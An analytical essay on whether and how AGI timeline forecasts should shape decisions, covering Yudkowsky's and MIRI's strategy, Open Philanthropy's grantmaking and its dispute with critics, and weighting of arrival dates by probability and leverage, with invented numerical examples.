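So Yudkowsky's first three steps are mostly an argument against paying for forecasts, since forecasts can't improve anyone's decision if they contain no information. To show that the date doesn't matter, he needs to show that one policy is close to the best whenever AGI comes. Such a policy exists if alignment is so hard that only an early start gives any hope. The chances of success below are invented to illustrate this.

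| Plan | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start basic alignment research now | 1% | 20% |
| Start the same research in ten years | 0% | 10% |
| Improve the safety of current methods | 5% | 6% |

Starting basic research now is better than starting it later for both AGI arrival dates, so the case against delay doesn't depend on a forecast. But a forecast does affect which research to start, because anyone who thinks AGI has more than about a 78% chance of arriving in ten years should work on current methods.

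The forecast doesn't affect both choices if work on current methods has almost no chance of success at either date. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in September 2021. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and thought hard work alone could not fix it, because no group could align a powerful AGI in the few months or years before a rival built a dangerous one. He advised people to prepare to exploit some unexpected breakthrough. He also wanted a team of trusted researchers who could run large machine-learning projects in secret, because he thought people would need one if any breakthrough came.

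Yudkowsky's plan is the same at every date because he is pessimistic about alignment. A less pessimistic person could agree with everything he says about forecasting and still need a rough date to plan around.

The lead-time argument in johnswentworth's post supplied part of the missing premise. A commenter replied that some long projects are worth starting only if there is time to finish them. johnswentworth answered that the best basic research addresses problems shared by many approaches, so each advance helps several of them along the way and the work can be useful without waiting decades. This makes the value of basic research depend less on AGI arriving late, provided researchers can tell which problems are shared.

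Another commenter, Daniel Paleka, argued that if AGI came within ten years it would probably resemble current models, while a later one might use a different design, which could make methods for understanding today's networks useless. johnswentworth agreed that this was highly relevant, but thought forecasters should study the likely design directly. Adam Jermyn replied that the date and the design are connected. If people lost the ability to make chips, AGI would take longer, and researchers would have time to find a different design. So the date is some evidence about which research will be useful, even for someone who cares only about the design.

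A forum comment, *Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance*, takes a more moderate position. It argues that whether AGI has a 1% or a 10% chance of arriving by 2050 matters, because that affects whether people should work on alignment at all. It gives much less weight to the difference between one third and two thirds, and less still to the difference between 15% and 30% by 2030.

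The two-grant example mostly supports this. A funder who goes from 15% to 30% for the ten-year date still chooses the education grant. One who goes from one third to two thirds should switch, but gains only a third of a unit. Some forecasters, though, have changed their estimates by much more. Someone replied to the comment by asking about medians of 2050 and 2027. In the example, a change of that size would make the education grant nearly worthless.

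### Yudkowsky's own expectations

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky accepted that anyone who plans implicitly treats some futures as more likely than others, and that his own behaviour pointed to a median AGI date "well before 2050". He had deliberately not worked out a year. He worried that a stated probability would be less accurate than the intuition behind it, and that thinking about dates was bad for people's mental health, including his own.

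Cotra pressed him on this in the dialogues. She said that he presented himself as more uncertain than Christiano but was more confident that powerful AGI would come soon. She thought this should lead to different predictions about the next few years, and asked him for some. He mostly declined, saying that it was daring enough to claim to know anything about the future. He did predict that AI would take less and less time to pass through the range of human ability, as it had in Go compared with chess. He and Christiano had trouble turning this into a bet, since Christiano also expected AI to pass through that range quickly.

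Cotra cited Yudkowsky's bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, as proof that Yudkowsky could make strong predictions about timing. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not wiped out humanity by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

Yudkowsky could have accepted this bet without thinking humanity was more likely than not to be gone by then, because he had the use of the money for thirteen years. Doubling in that time is equivalent to about 5.5% annual interest above inflation. Someone who expected to earn 5% a year on the money would break even if the chance of extinction were only about 6%. The bet shows that Yudkowsky took an early catastrophe seriously, but it is weak evidence of his median. Cotra also thought he put the chance of doom by 2030 above two in three, but according to an editor's note in the published log,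 she had misunderstood him.

The same disagreement came up in MIRI's question session on the dialogues in March 2022. Christiano said that he answered questions with broad probability distributions, while Yudkowsky would avoid answering by saying that the future is hard to predict. Rohin Shah said that he tried to represent the full range of possible futures and did not see why anyone should reason mainly from one of them. A participant called Vaniver compared Yudkowsky's approach to founding a company. Vaniver said that it helps to have one detailed plan in which everything works, even if events will almost certainly turn out differently, because making the plan exposes parts that do not fit together.

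Vaniver's defence works better for designing a plan than for choosing between plans. A founder with one detailed plan still has to decide how long the money must last. Yudkowsky had a view on how long AGI would take, and he avoided false precision by leaving it vague. But colleagues who relied on his judgement couldn't see how much that view affected the plan.

### What MIRI did

For most of its history, MIRI worked on a general theory of how to align advanced AI, a reasonable choice for people who could not say when AGI would arrive or what it would look like. But in its 2017 strategy update, MIRI reported that its researchers had moderately raised their probability of AGI before 2035, and it adjusted its plans. It concluded that existing AI organisations would matter more, since new ones had less time to emerge, and that it should favour research that could produce results sooner and apply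 to systems like those that existed then.

This was four years before Yudkowsky's essay, and it is hard to reconcile with a policy that ignores dates. It does fit his later admission that planners act on an implicit distribution, because MIRI changed its plans after a rough shift in its staff's judgement, without building a detailed model or settling on a year.

MIRI's next moves had less to do with AGI timelines. In 2018 it decided to keep most new research private by default, to avoid helping anyone build AGI. At the end of 2020 it reported that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, which would have been a reason to change direction regardless of when AGI was expected.

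In 2021, before MIRI turned to the public, Yudkowsky argued against a similar approach. That September, one of the invited researchers asked him whether public fear could slow AI down. He replied that it might gain three months, or perhaps two years, while losing a lot of goodwill, and asked what the delay would be for if everyone still died at the end. He also feared that governments would respond by racing to build AGI themselves. In March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

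In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it had found the public and governments more willing to listen than it expected. Its main aim became an international agreement to stop the development of AI smarter than humans. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

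Expected time played a part in this change, since research can fail to succeed "in time" only if there is a rough deadline. If MIRI had been certain that AGI was sixty years away, it would have had a much stronger reason to try another research programme. But it did not need to know whether AGI was five or fifteen years away, because it thought the research would probably take longer than either. The new political opening was a separate reason to act, and might have justified a campaign even if MIRI's view of the date had stayed the same.

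### If the warning has already come

Yudkowsky always made an exception for the final period before AGI. He did not expect good information about timing "until the end is in sight", and perhaps not even then. His policy assumes two years of warning, so if AGI is two to five years away, planners are already in that period or close to it. In that case, his argument gives them no reason to ignore the date. It also supports relying on direct evidence, such as METR's measurements of how fast an AI company is progressing, rather than on comparisons with brains.

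The evidence may remain hard to interpret. In November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo were looking at much the same systems, but their dates were still more than a decade apart. Yudkowsky wrote that people disagreed in this way shortly before the first flight. Such disagreement could also occur when AGI is far off, so it does not on its own show that AGI is near.

For MIRI, a very early date mainly strengthens the case for buying time. Suppose AGI is three years away, basic research has no chance of succeeding by then, and work on current methods has a 3% chance. A campaign with a 20% chance of delaying AGI until thirty years from now would give basic research a 4% chance overall, provided somebody continued it, so the campaign would be slightly better than work on current methods. If the campaign had only a 10% chance of winning that delay, the overall figure would fall to 2% and the campaign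 would be worse. When AGI is this close, MIRI's choice depends less on the exact year than on whether governments can be persuaded to stop.

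## How Open Philanthropy used its timelines

MIRI worked only on AI, so a new forecast could change its methods but not its subject. Open Philanthropy also funded causes such as immigration policy and macroeconomic policy, and how much money and staff time it should give each depended partly on how likely AGI was to arrive fairly soon. A grantmaker can leave most of the work to later donors if it is sure that AGI is a century away, but not if it thinks AGI might be fifteen years away.

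### A 10% chance within twenty years

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 6 May that year, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10%. He said this view was important to Open Philanthropy's plan to rank the cause so highly. Without it, he thought, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower-ranked one.

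He was only fairly confident of the 10%. He was highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would give at least 1%.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post, Karnofsky judged the cause by Open Philanthropy's usual criteria: how much is at stake, how little others are doing about it, and whether a donor can help. He thought the stakes were far higher than in any of the organisation's US policy causes, which more than made up for the low chance that the work would matter within twenty years. Few others were working on the problem. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an earlier review by the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, put the yearly budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

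Karnofsky looked twenty years ahead because he considered that timeframe urgent by a philanthropist's standards. Donors are good at supporting the slow growth of organisations and research fields, which has often taken a very long time to produce results.

An invented example shows how such a probability can affect a budget. Suppose a grantmaker can fund two kinds of technical research. A million dollars spent on making current AI methods safer does 60 units of good if transformative AI arrives within twenty years, but only 1 unit if it arrives later, because researchers will probably have moved on to other methods. A million dollars spent on general theory does 40 units in the first case and 2 in the second. These figures apply when the grantmaker already spends $10 million on AI. At $20 million, the next million does half as much good because the best projects are already funded. A million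 dollars spent on any other cause does 5 units, so the grantmaker should keep adding to the AI budget until the next million would do only 5 units there too.

| Chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Current methods | General theory | Better research | Best AI budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 2.4 | General theory | $5 million |
| 10% | 6.9 | 5.8 | Current methods | $14 million |
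| 30% | 18.7 | 13.4 | Current methods | $37 million |
| 50% | 30.5 | 21.0 | Current methods | $61 million |

Raising the estimate from 1% to 10% nearly triples the budget and makes research on current methods the better choice. Raising it from 10% to 50% more than quadruples the budget but doesn't change which research is better. A funder with these options needs a fairly good estimate to set the budget, but only a rough one to choose the research.

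### Where the 10% came from

Karnofsky looked first at surveys of AI researchers. The one he found most useful implied a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs by 2024 (median answer) or 2034 (mean answer). But he gave surveys little weight because he thought people answered them without thinking hard. He also found few trends worth extrapolating.

He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers who were also his friends: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been listing the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. The list did not seem especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined views pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

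Karnofsky admitted that his friends were not a representative sample and that trying to estimate the date might be "an entirely futile exercise". Yudkowsky wrote something similar five years later. But Karnofsky still had a budget to set, and he thought he could tell a 10% chance from a 5% one. For example, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years at no more than 5%. He also said his estimate for AI would have been lower if, for example, the list of unsolved problems had been longer and more varied.

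The decision at first led Open Philanthropy to commit more staff time than money, because few good grants were available. Karnofsky planned to fund existing safety organisations, technical research on accidents, independent policy analysis, and fellowships to bring more people into the field. He said he preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios to work that depended on precise predictions.

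The forecast affected his view of technical research as a whole. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early safety research would be irrelevant. He gave that objection less weight once he focused on the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. Talking to researchers about specific open problems also convinced him that many were worth working on whenever it arrived. So the forecast was one of two reasons for funding technical research at all, but it did little to help him choose between projects.

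### What the later reports were for

Over the next five years Open Philanthropy produced several long reports on timing, including Cotra's. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, wrote in his 2021 summary, *AI Timelines*, that the reports were meant to inform the organisation's grants for the long-term future. He compared several methods and gave his own overall estimate.

| Basis for the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
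|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| How long people have tried to build it, and how much they have invested | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

The methods give very different estimates for 2100 but much closer ones for 2036, the end of the twenty-year window that Karnofsky used in 2016. In the invented example, the lowest 2036 estimate gives a budget of $11 million and the highest gives $26 million, and current methods are better at both. Whether the median is 2050 or 2060 would matter even less, unless the change also affected the chance of an early arrival.

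The reports left Karnofsky's figure for 2036 about where it had been before he commissioned them, but they might have changed it. He wrote that he and his colleagues had acted as if they were trying to prove themselves wrong. They put vague arguments into a form that experts could attack, then paid outside experts to review them. If the reviewers had shown that the chance by 2036 was nearer 1%, Open Philanthropy would have lost its main reason for ranking AI so highly. The reviews were worthwhile because the organisation was about to commit a large part of its future spending.

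In his reply to Yudkowsky that December, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he said Cotra's report was the largest input into his own timeline that did not depend on trusting somebody else's judgement. He valued it mainly for moving people away from the common intuition that AGI was nowhere close and could be ignored. He did not think it should change the minds of people who already expected AGI soon for unrelated reasons. Some people he knew had read the same analysis and had median timelines of fifteen years or less, while his was about forty.

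Part of the reply defends Cotra's date as a soft upper bound, since somebody may find a cheaper route to transformative AI before anyone can afford the one whose cost she estimated. But Karnofsky also quotes a passage from the report in which Cotra wrote that other errors probably made her date too early. She therefore preferred to treat it as a rough central estimate, and Yudkowsky had reason to read it that way too.

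Karnofsky said that he and Cotra had deliberately moved their dates for AGI later, because they thought anyone predicting something so extreme should bear the burden of proof. A commenter pointed out that in deciding what to do, the burden falls instead on people who expect AGI late, since they can easily put off preparing for it. Karnofsky agreed, and said he often acted as though AGI were only ten to fifteen years away. So his stated median was a poor guide to the dates he had in mind when making grants.

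### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (20 December 2025), Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy's late dates for AGI and low estimates of risk had been "in control of funding". His main examples were Cotra's median of thirty years and a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. He also accused the organisation of promoting these views to the public.

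As his most specific evidence, he recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were representative of its views. By his account, they also said that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views and should address its case to them. If he remembers correctly, a median timeline estimate could affect a grant even when it didn't appear in the grant's written justification.

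Yudkowsky asked insiders to prove him wrong with evidence that, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people who expected earlier dates or greater danger had real power over substantial funding. He would not accept evidence that Open Philanthropy let staff disagree or invited critics to give talks. He also would not accept its public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared those statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship interrupting the call to the lifeboats to announce a 10% chance that the ship will sink within the week.

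### Which dates the grants were for

Rohin Shah agreed with Yudkowsky about what Open Philanthropy had believed. He thought that if one had to assign beliefs to the whole organisation in about 2020, they would be a median AGI timeline of roughly thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin. But he thought these beliefs had not made much difference to its technical grants, because grantmakers and researchers almost always prefer to plan for earlier and more dangerous scenarios, which they have a better chance of influencing.

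Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety lab Redwood Research, appears to have written a reply that went further. His impression was that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios where AI arrived sooner and posed more risk than in its supposed official view. Many of its staff thought work would do more good in those scenarios, and many also considered them more likely than the official view implied. He argued that a funder who simply assumed AI was more than thirty years away, with less than a 10% risk, would have run a completely different programme.

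In the invented example, with a 10% chance of an early arrival, research on current methods does 6.9 units of good on average, and 6 of those units come from the early scenario. A grantmaker could therefore think the later date nine times as likely and still choose grants almost entirely for their value in the early scenario. A funder's median timeline is not enough to determine which scenario its grants are meant to prepare for.

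Shlegeris cited Karnofsky's 2016 post as evidence, and it confirms that the possibility of AGI arriving early raised the priority of the whole cause. But the post came before most of the grants, so it can't show how staff chose them. Shlegeris relied on his own impression for that, and he acknowledged that he had backed up only some of his claims.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He said that preparing for an early date excuses the well-dressed passenger only if people would have taken the danger less seriously without him. He thought it was ChatGPT that finally changed people's minds, and that Open Philanthropy's influence was strongly harmful afterwards. Shlegeris objected that the comparison left out that this passenger was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

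Yudkowsky suggested another way a funder's median could affect its grants. He expected that if a funder told researchers that AGI was probably far off and probably wouldn't kill everyone, but that the funder would pay for papers just in case, the papers it got would do more harm than good. He attributed this partly to who would apply and get funded, and partly to researchers knowing what the funder wanted to hear, but he could not estimate how much each contributed.

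Shah had expected this objection. He recalled that when he worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group that Open Philanthropy funded, he asked an Open Philanthropy staff member about their beliefs. They refused to answer because they did not want grantees to adapt to those beliefs. He found this frustrating and argued with them. His account is quite different from what Yudkowsky remembers staff telling MIRI, but both could be true, since staff may not have all behaved the same way. Shah accepted that researchers might have conformed anyway.

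One commenter in the thread tried to test for this kind of conformity. Yudkowsky had cited a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, who he thought had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. The commenter replied that in 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had predicted in 2020 that one would cost $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy should have given a much higher estimate.

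Yudkowsky answered that Open Philanthropy rewarded disagreement only when it favoured later dates and lower risk. By his account, all the prize money in its contest for essays challenging its views on AI went to such arguments. Even so, he moved somewhat towards the simpler explanation that the superforecasters had been honest but wrong. The contest supports his claim, but it awarded prizes for essays and does not show that researchers with grants changed their work.

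### Good predictions and good decisions

Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, replied that he now thinks transformative AI will more likely than not arrive by about 2031. He accepted that his earlier dates might count as bad predictions, depending on how foreseeable the change was, but not that bad predictions prove bad decisions. Forecasting takes a lot of work, and he often tries to do only as much as a good decision requires. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy or sell a share and how to limit the risk, but not the probability of every possible future price.

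In 2021 he had thought the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%, and he could sympathise with estimates as high as 40–50%. Any figure in that range seemed enough to justify urgent action. He also said he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and whether it was already doing the most important of those things.

This is the most direct answer to Yudkowsky's challenge, because Karnofsky had the power that Yudkowsky asked about and used some of it to plan for early dates. However, he did not name any grants that he made as a result. His argument is also a better guide to what to fund than to how much to spend. In the invented example, a funder at 10% and one at 50% would support the same research, but the second should spend more than four times as much. If the true figure was near the top of Karnofsky's range,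 Open Philanthropy could have chosen its grants well and still made too few of them.

Karnofsky thought that following the people who expected AGI soonest would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less work on policy. Some seemed to measure success by how much money was given out, and wanted generous funding for anything that could plausibly use it. He said he would not wish for more of this attitude even if AGI were now a year away.

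MIRI's own turn to policy in 2024 supports him on that point. But Karnofsky compares his decisions only with the advice of one group. A funder with a more accurate forecast could have ignored that advice and started hiring policy staff, or looking for good research groups, several years sooner. Whether he lost much by expecting AGI later depends on how many such opportunities existed, which is hard to establish now.

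### What the grant records show

Everyone in the dispute was recalling events from at least three years earlier, and several of them had reputations at stake. Grant records are a useful check on their recollections, but they list recipients and amounts and seldom include the grantmaker's AGI timeline.

In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, forum user 22tom (2024) added up the technical AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's database. As of October 2024, that year's grants totaled $28 million, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Spending had peaked in 2022. Excluding evaluations, it had since fallen by about 80%, which implies a drop from roughly $45 million to $9 million.

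AGI forecasts moved earlier over the same period. If they had been the main influence on technical spending, that spending should have risen. The growing share for evaluations might reflect the earlier forecasts, since measuring current models gives useful results quickly, but it might equally reflect the number of new models to test.

Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave a more ordinary explanation for how little it had funded over a year or two. It had too few people to assess grants, partly because it struggled to hire staff with the right technical knowledge. When it looked for opportunities it was missing, it also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. Karnofsky had described much the same shortages in 2016. Good grants are more valuable if AGI will arrive sooner, but a funder still needs staff to find them.

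The database is also incomplete. During the argument about superforecasters, a commenter searched it for AI forecasts that Steinhardt had commissioned, found nothing, and concluded that Open Philanthropy had probably not paid for them. Steinhardt replied that it had, and guessed that no grant appeared under his name because the money went straight to the forecasting company. Some relevant views were private too. Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI said they took early dates seriously but did not want this known.

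Concerns other than AGI timelines could also determine the size of a grant. According to a commenter in the thread, Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have justified an early grant to MIRI of anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. The same commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more in later years. If this account is right, MIRI's reputation reduced the early grant by up to $1 million, and an earlier median estimate for AGI would not necessarily have increased it.

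There is also some evidence that Open Philanthropy was not committed to Cotra's dates. Tom Davidson's extension of her model, which pointed to an earlier arrival, came out two months after ChatGPT, but someone who had worked on the extension's engineering said in the thread that a version of the basic model and argument existed by December 2021. So about a year before ChatGPT made early dates more widely accepted, Open Philanthropy was already paying for work that contradicted its best-known forecast.

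The 2016 posts are better evidence than anything in the 2025 thread, because Karnofsky wrote them when he made the decision and had no later criticism to answer. They show that the expected date of AGI affected how much attention Open Philanthropy gave AI and helped persuade him that technical research was worth funding at all. For the choice among technical grants, the evidence is mostly the memories of Shah and Shlegeris, but the fall in spending after 2022 fits their view better than Yudkowsky's. Nobody in the thread named a technical grant that Open Philanthropy had made or refused because its median estimate for AGI was thirty years away. Shah did not know whether that estimate had affected grants for persuading the public that AGI might come soon, though he recalled few such projects being ready for funding in 2020.

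### When the chance is no longer 10%

If AGI is probably two to five years away, a funder no longer needs a forecast to decide whether AI should be a high priority. In the invented example, a 95% chance of arrival within twenty years raises the best budget to $114 million, and it makes little difference whether the true chance is 90% or 99%.

Spending that much well is harder, because hiring and training grantmakers takes time. A funder with too few of them now may not be able to use a larger budget before AGI arrives.

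A date this close also weakens Shah's argument that timelines hardly affected technical grants. When the choice was between AGI in fifteen years and in thirty, grantmakers could aim at the earlier date and still fund most kinds of research. When the choice is between three years and ten, aiming at the earlier date rules out many projects because of their lead times. Karnofsky once asked what to do with only three years left as a check on his other plans. A funder who now expects AGI by 2030 has to answer that question before approving any technical grant.

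## Whether to plan for the likeliest date or the one where work counts most

Karnofsky often acted as though AGI would arrive decades before his own median date, and Shah thought most grantmakers and researchers leaned the same way. Planning for an unlikely date can make sense when work would do much more good if AGI arrived then.

### Probability times leverage

A date's weight in planning should be its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good an extra unit of money or work does if AGI arrives then. Suppose a researcher divides the future into three periods and assigns each a made-up leverage.

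| Arrival of AGI | Probability | Leverage | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 3 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Middle | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Late | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 22% |

The middle period gets the most weight, even though work would do more good if AGI came early. The late period is as likely as the middle one but gets half the weight. The early period would get the most weight only if its leverage were above 4, or if its probability were above about 27%, with the added probability taken from the late period.

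These weights show where to look for good projects, but they don't determine which project to choose, because one project can help at several dates. A project that does 3 units of good if AGI comes early and 1 unit if it comes in the middle period is worth 1.0 on average. One that does 2 units in the middle period and nothing otherwise is worth only 0.8. The researcher should choose the first, even though it does the most good in the early period and the middle period has more weight.

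### Reasons to favour early or late dates

The AI safety writer Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists four reasons to act on shorter timelines and five to act on longer ones. He starts with the point that few people would get to work on the problem if AGI came soon. Cotton-Barratt (2015) had argued more generally, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, that other things being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early, because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will work on these risks later.

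Extra safety work could be much more valuable if AGI comes early. Suppose the benefit grows with the logarithm of the field's total work, so each doubling adds the same amount. If the field will have done 5,000 person-years of work before an early AGI and 50,000 before a late one, an extra person-year adds ten times as much benefit in the early case.

Delaney's second reason is that the near future is easier to predict. If AGI comes soon, today's companies will probably build it with something like today's methods, and researchers can already study both. If it comes after a long slump and a change of method, it is much less clear what would help. An older essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, treats the same difficulty of predicting the far future as a reason to delay some work, since people who start too soon may work on the wrong problem.

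He also thinks it is easier to switch from short timelines to long ones than the other way round. Someone who prepares for AGI in 2028 has time to make a new plan if it doesn't arrive, but someone who prepares for 2045 may not if it arrives early. This argument fails for work that takes many years no matter when it starts, such as building a community of researchers.

But many people in AI safety are still junior and would have more influence if AGI came later. Some work, perhaps including certain international agreements, needs many steps in sequence, and some becomes useful only after years of growth. Delaney adds that if the current US administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI, political prospects may be better on a longer timeline.

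His remaining reason for acting on short timelines and one of his reasons for acting on long ones depend on how dangerous AGI is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in the early scenarios, where people are least prepared. If it is very likely, the early scenarios may be hopeless, and the best chance of survival may lie in the late ones. Delaney refers here to a logistic success curve, on which a little extra effort helps in proportion to the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. Effort therefore helps most when success and failure are equally likely. The table applies this curve to two hypothetical people who agree about when AGI will arrive.

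| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Optimist's chance of catastrophe | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Optimist's share of weight | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| Pessimist's chance of catastrophe | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| Pessimist's share of weight | 2% | 22% | 75% |

The optimist should give the early period the most weight, and the pessimist should almost ignore it. They already share a forecast, so better forecasting would not resolve their disagreement. The pessimist's figures also fit MIRI's current strategy, since a successful campaign to delay AGI moves probability from the early period to the late one.

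### Forethought's three scenarios

Delaney's last reason for favouring long timelines is that the best futures may be easier to reach if the world has longer to prepare. In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, a research organisation, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to put numbers on this. They compared three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

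If AGI arrives by 2027, they expect a current leading American company to build it first, in a world much like today's. Few industries besides software will have adopted AI widely, and no binding international agreement will cover the most powerful forms of AI. AI will then improve very fast, mostly through better software. AI safety funders will be fairly rich, thanks to investments in AI companies, but won't be able to spend most of the money well in time.

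By 2035 society will have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better. The US will probably still be ahead, but China might lead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have replaced today's leading companies. MacAskill and Taylor think the US and China are about equally likely to lead by 2045. If AGI arrives then, they expect slower progress after automation, which might give people time to assign large numbers of human-level AI workers to safety.

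They then separate two ways of doing good. The first is to reduce the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second is to improve that future, for example by making it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

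Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator is likely to control the world afterwards, but arguments about leverage usually consider only the reduction in risk. MacAskill and Taylor therefore estimated how good the future would be for each AGI date, on a scale where 0 is an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best, and that reaching one requires avoiding four kinds of failure. Each probability in the table below assumes that the world has avoided a takeover and the failures in earlier rows.

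| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect on values or to reconcile them | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
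| Value of the future, as listed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's first figure shows the reasoning. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival, and a 50% chance that a tiny group takes control if it does. The US has an 85% chance of gaining such an advantage, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. The total risk is therefore about 24% (5% from China and 19% from the US), which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. By 2045, the risk of a US coup falls to 7%, but China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 50%, so the total risk is about as high as in 2027.

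MacAskill's estimates are much lower, partly because he gives some weight to the idea that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies have good enough values. This hardly affects the comparison between dates, which depends on ratios. Both estimate that the future goes best if automation comes in 2035. Taylor estimates that it would be about 30% better than if automation came in 2027, and MacAskill about 50%.

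Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would manage this. They doubt that funders would, because money is hard to spend well when there is little time to start projects or train people. They conclude that work against takeover has the most leverage if AGI is two to ten years away, with direct work best when it is closer to two years away and funding best when it is closer to ten.

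They reach a different answer for work on improving the future, which they think has the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away. Takeover is less likely then, so improvements are more likely to matter. They are unsure whether improvements would also be easier to make. People would understand the problems better, but the AI safety community would probably have less influence over whoever was building AGI, especially if that was a government or a Chinese company.

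### How much the numbers can settle

MacAskill and Taylor describe all this as rough. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in their table, which makes the 2035 future 75% better than the 2045 one, not 93% better. The order of the three dates stays the same.

A bigger problem is that the larger differences come from the rows with the weakest support. The authors name extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of the 2027 future, but the row for it makes 2035 only 5% better than 2027 in Taylor's estimates and 8% better in MacAskill's. The two rows about values make it 25% and 47% better, respectively. Some of that also reflects concentrated power, since a ruling group of a hundred people would count there. But Taylor calls the numbers in these two rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the last one.

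The authors had expected later AGI to lead to a better future, because the early scenarios seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds after considering how likely China was to lead in the later scenarios. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that preventing a takeover is worth more when the future that follows its prevention is better.

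That point holds even though the numbers are weak. But the note doesn't estimate how much anyone could reduce the risk of takeover at each date, so its advice to researchers and funders rests on judgement for that half of the calculation. It also leaves out the probability of each date, which the weighting rule needs as well.

The probability of each date may matter more than the leverage a researcher would have. For example, a researcher who could cut the risk by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario and by 1 point in the 2035 one has 17% more leverage in 2027 on Taylor's figures and 3% less on MacAskill's. Either difference would be outweighed if the date with less leverage were a fifth more likely than the other. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the relative odds by far more than that, so a better forecast would be more useful to this researcher than a better estimate of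 leverage.

The opposite could be true for a funder. If money can do almost nothing before 2028 and a great deal by 2035, it could make sense to plan for the later date even given Kokotajlo's high probability for 2027.

### Choosing one date to plan around

Few people will multiply probability by leverage before each decision, so several writers have suggested a simpler default. Delaney tentatively finds the reasons for acting on shorter timelines a bit stronger and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived.

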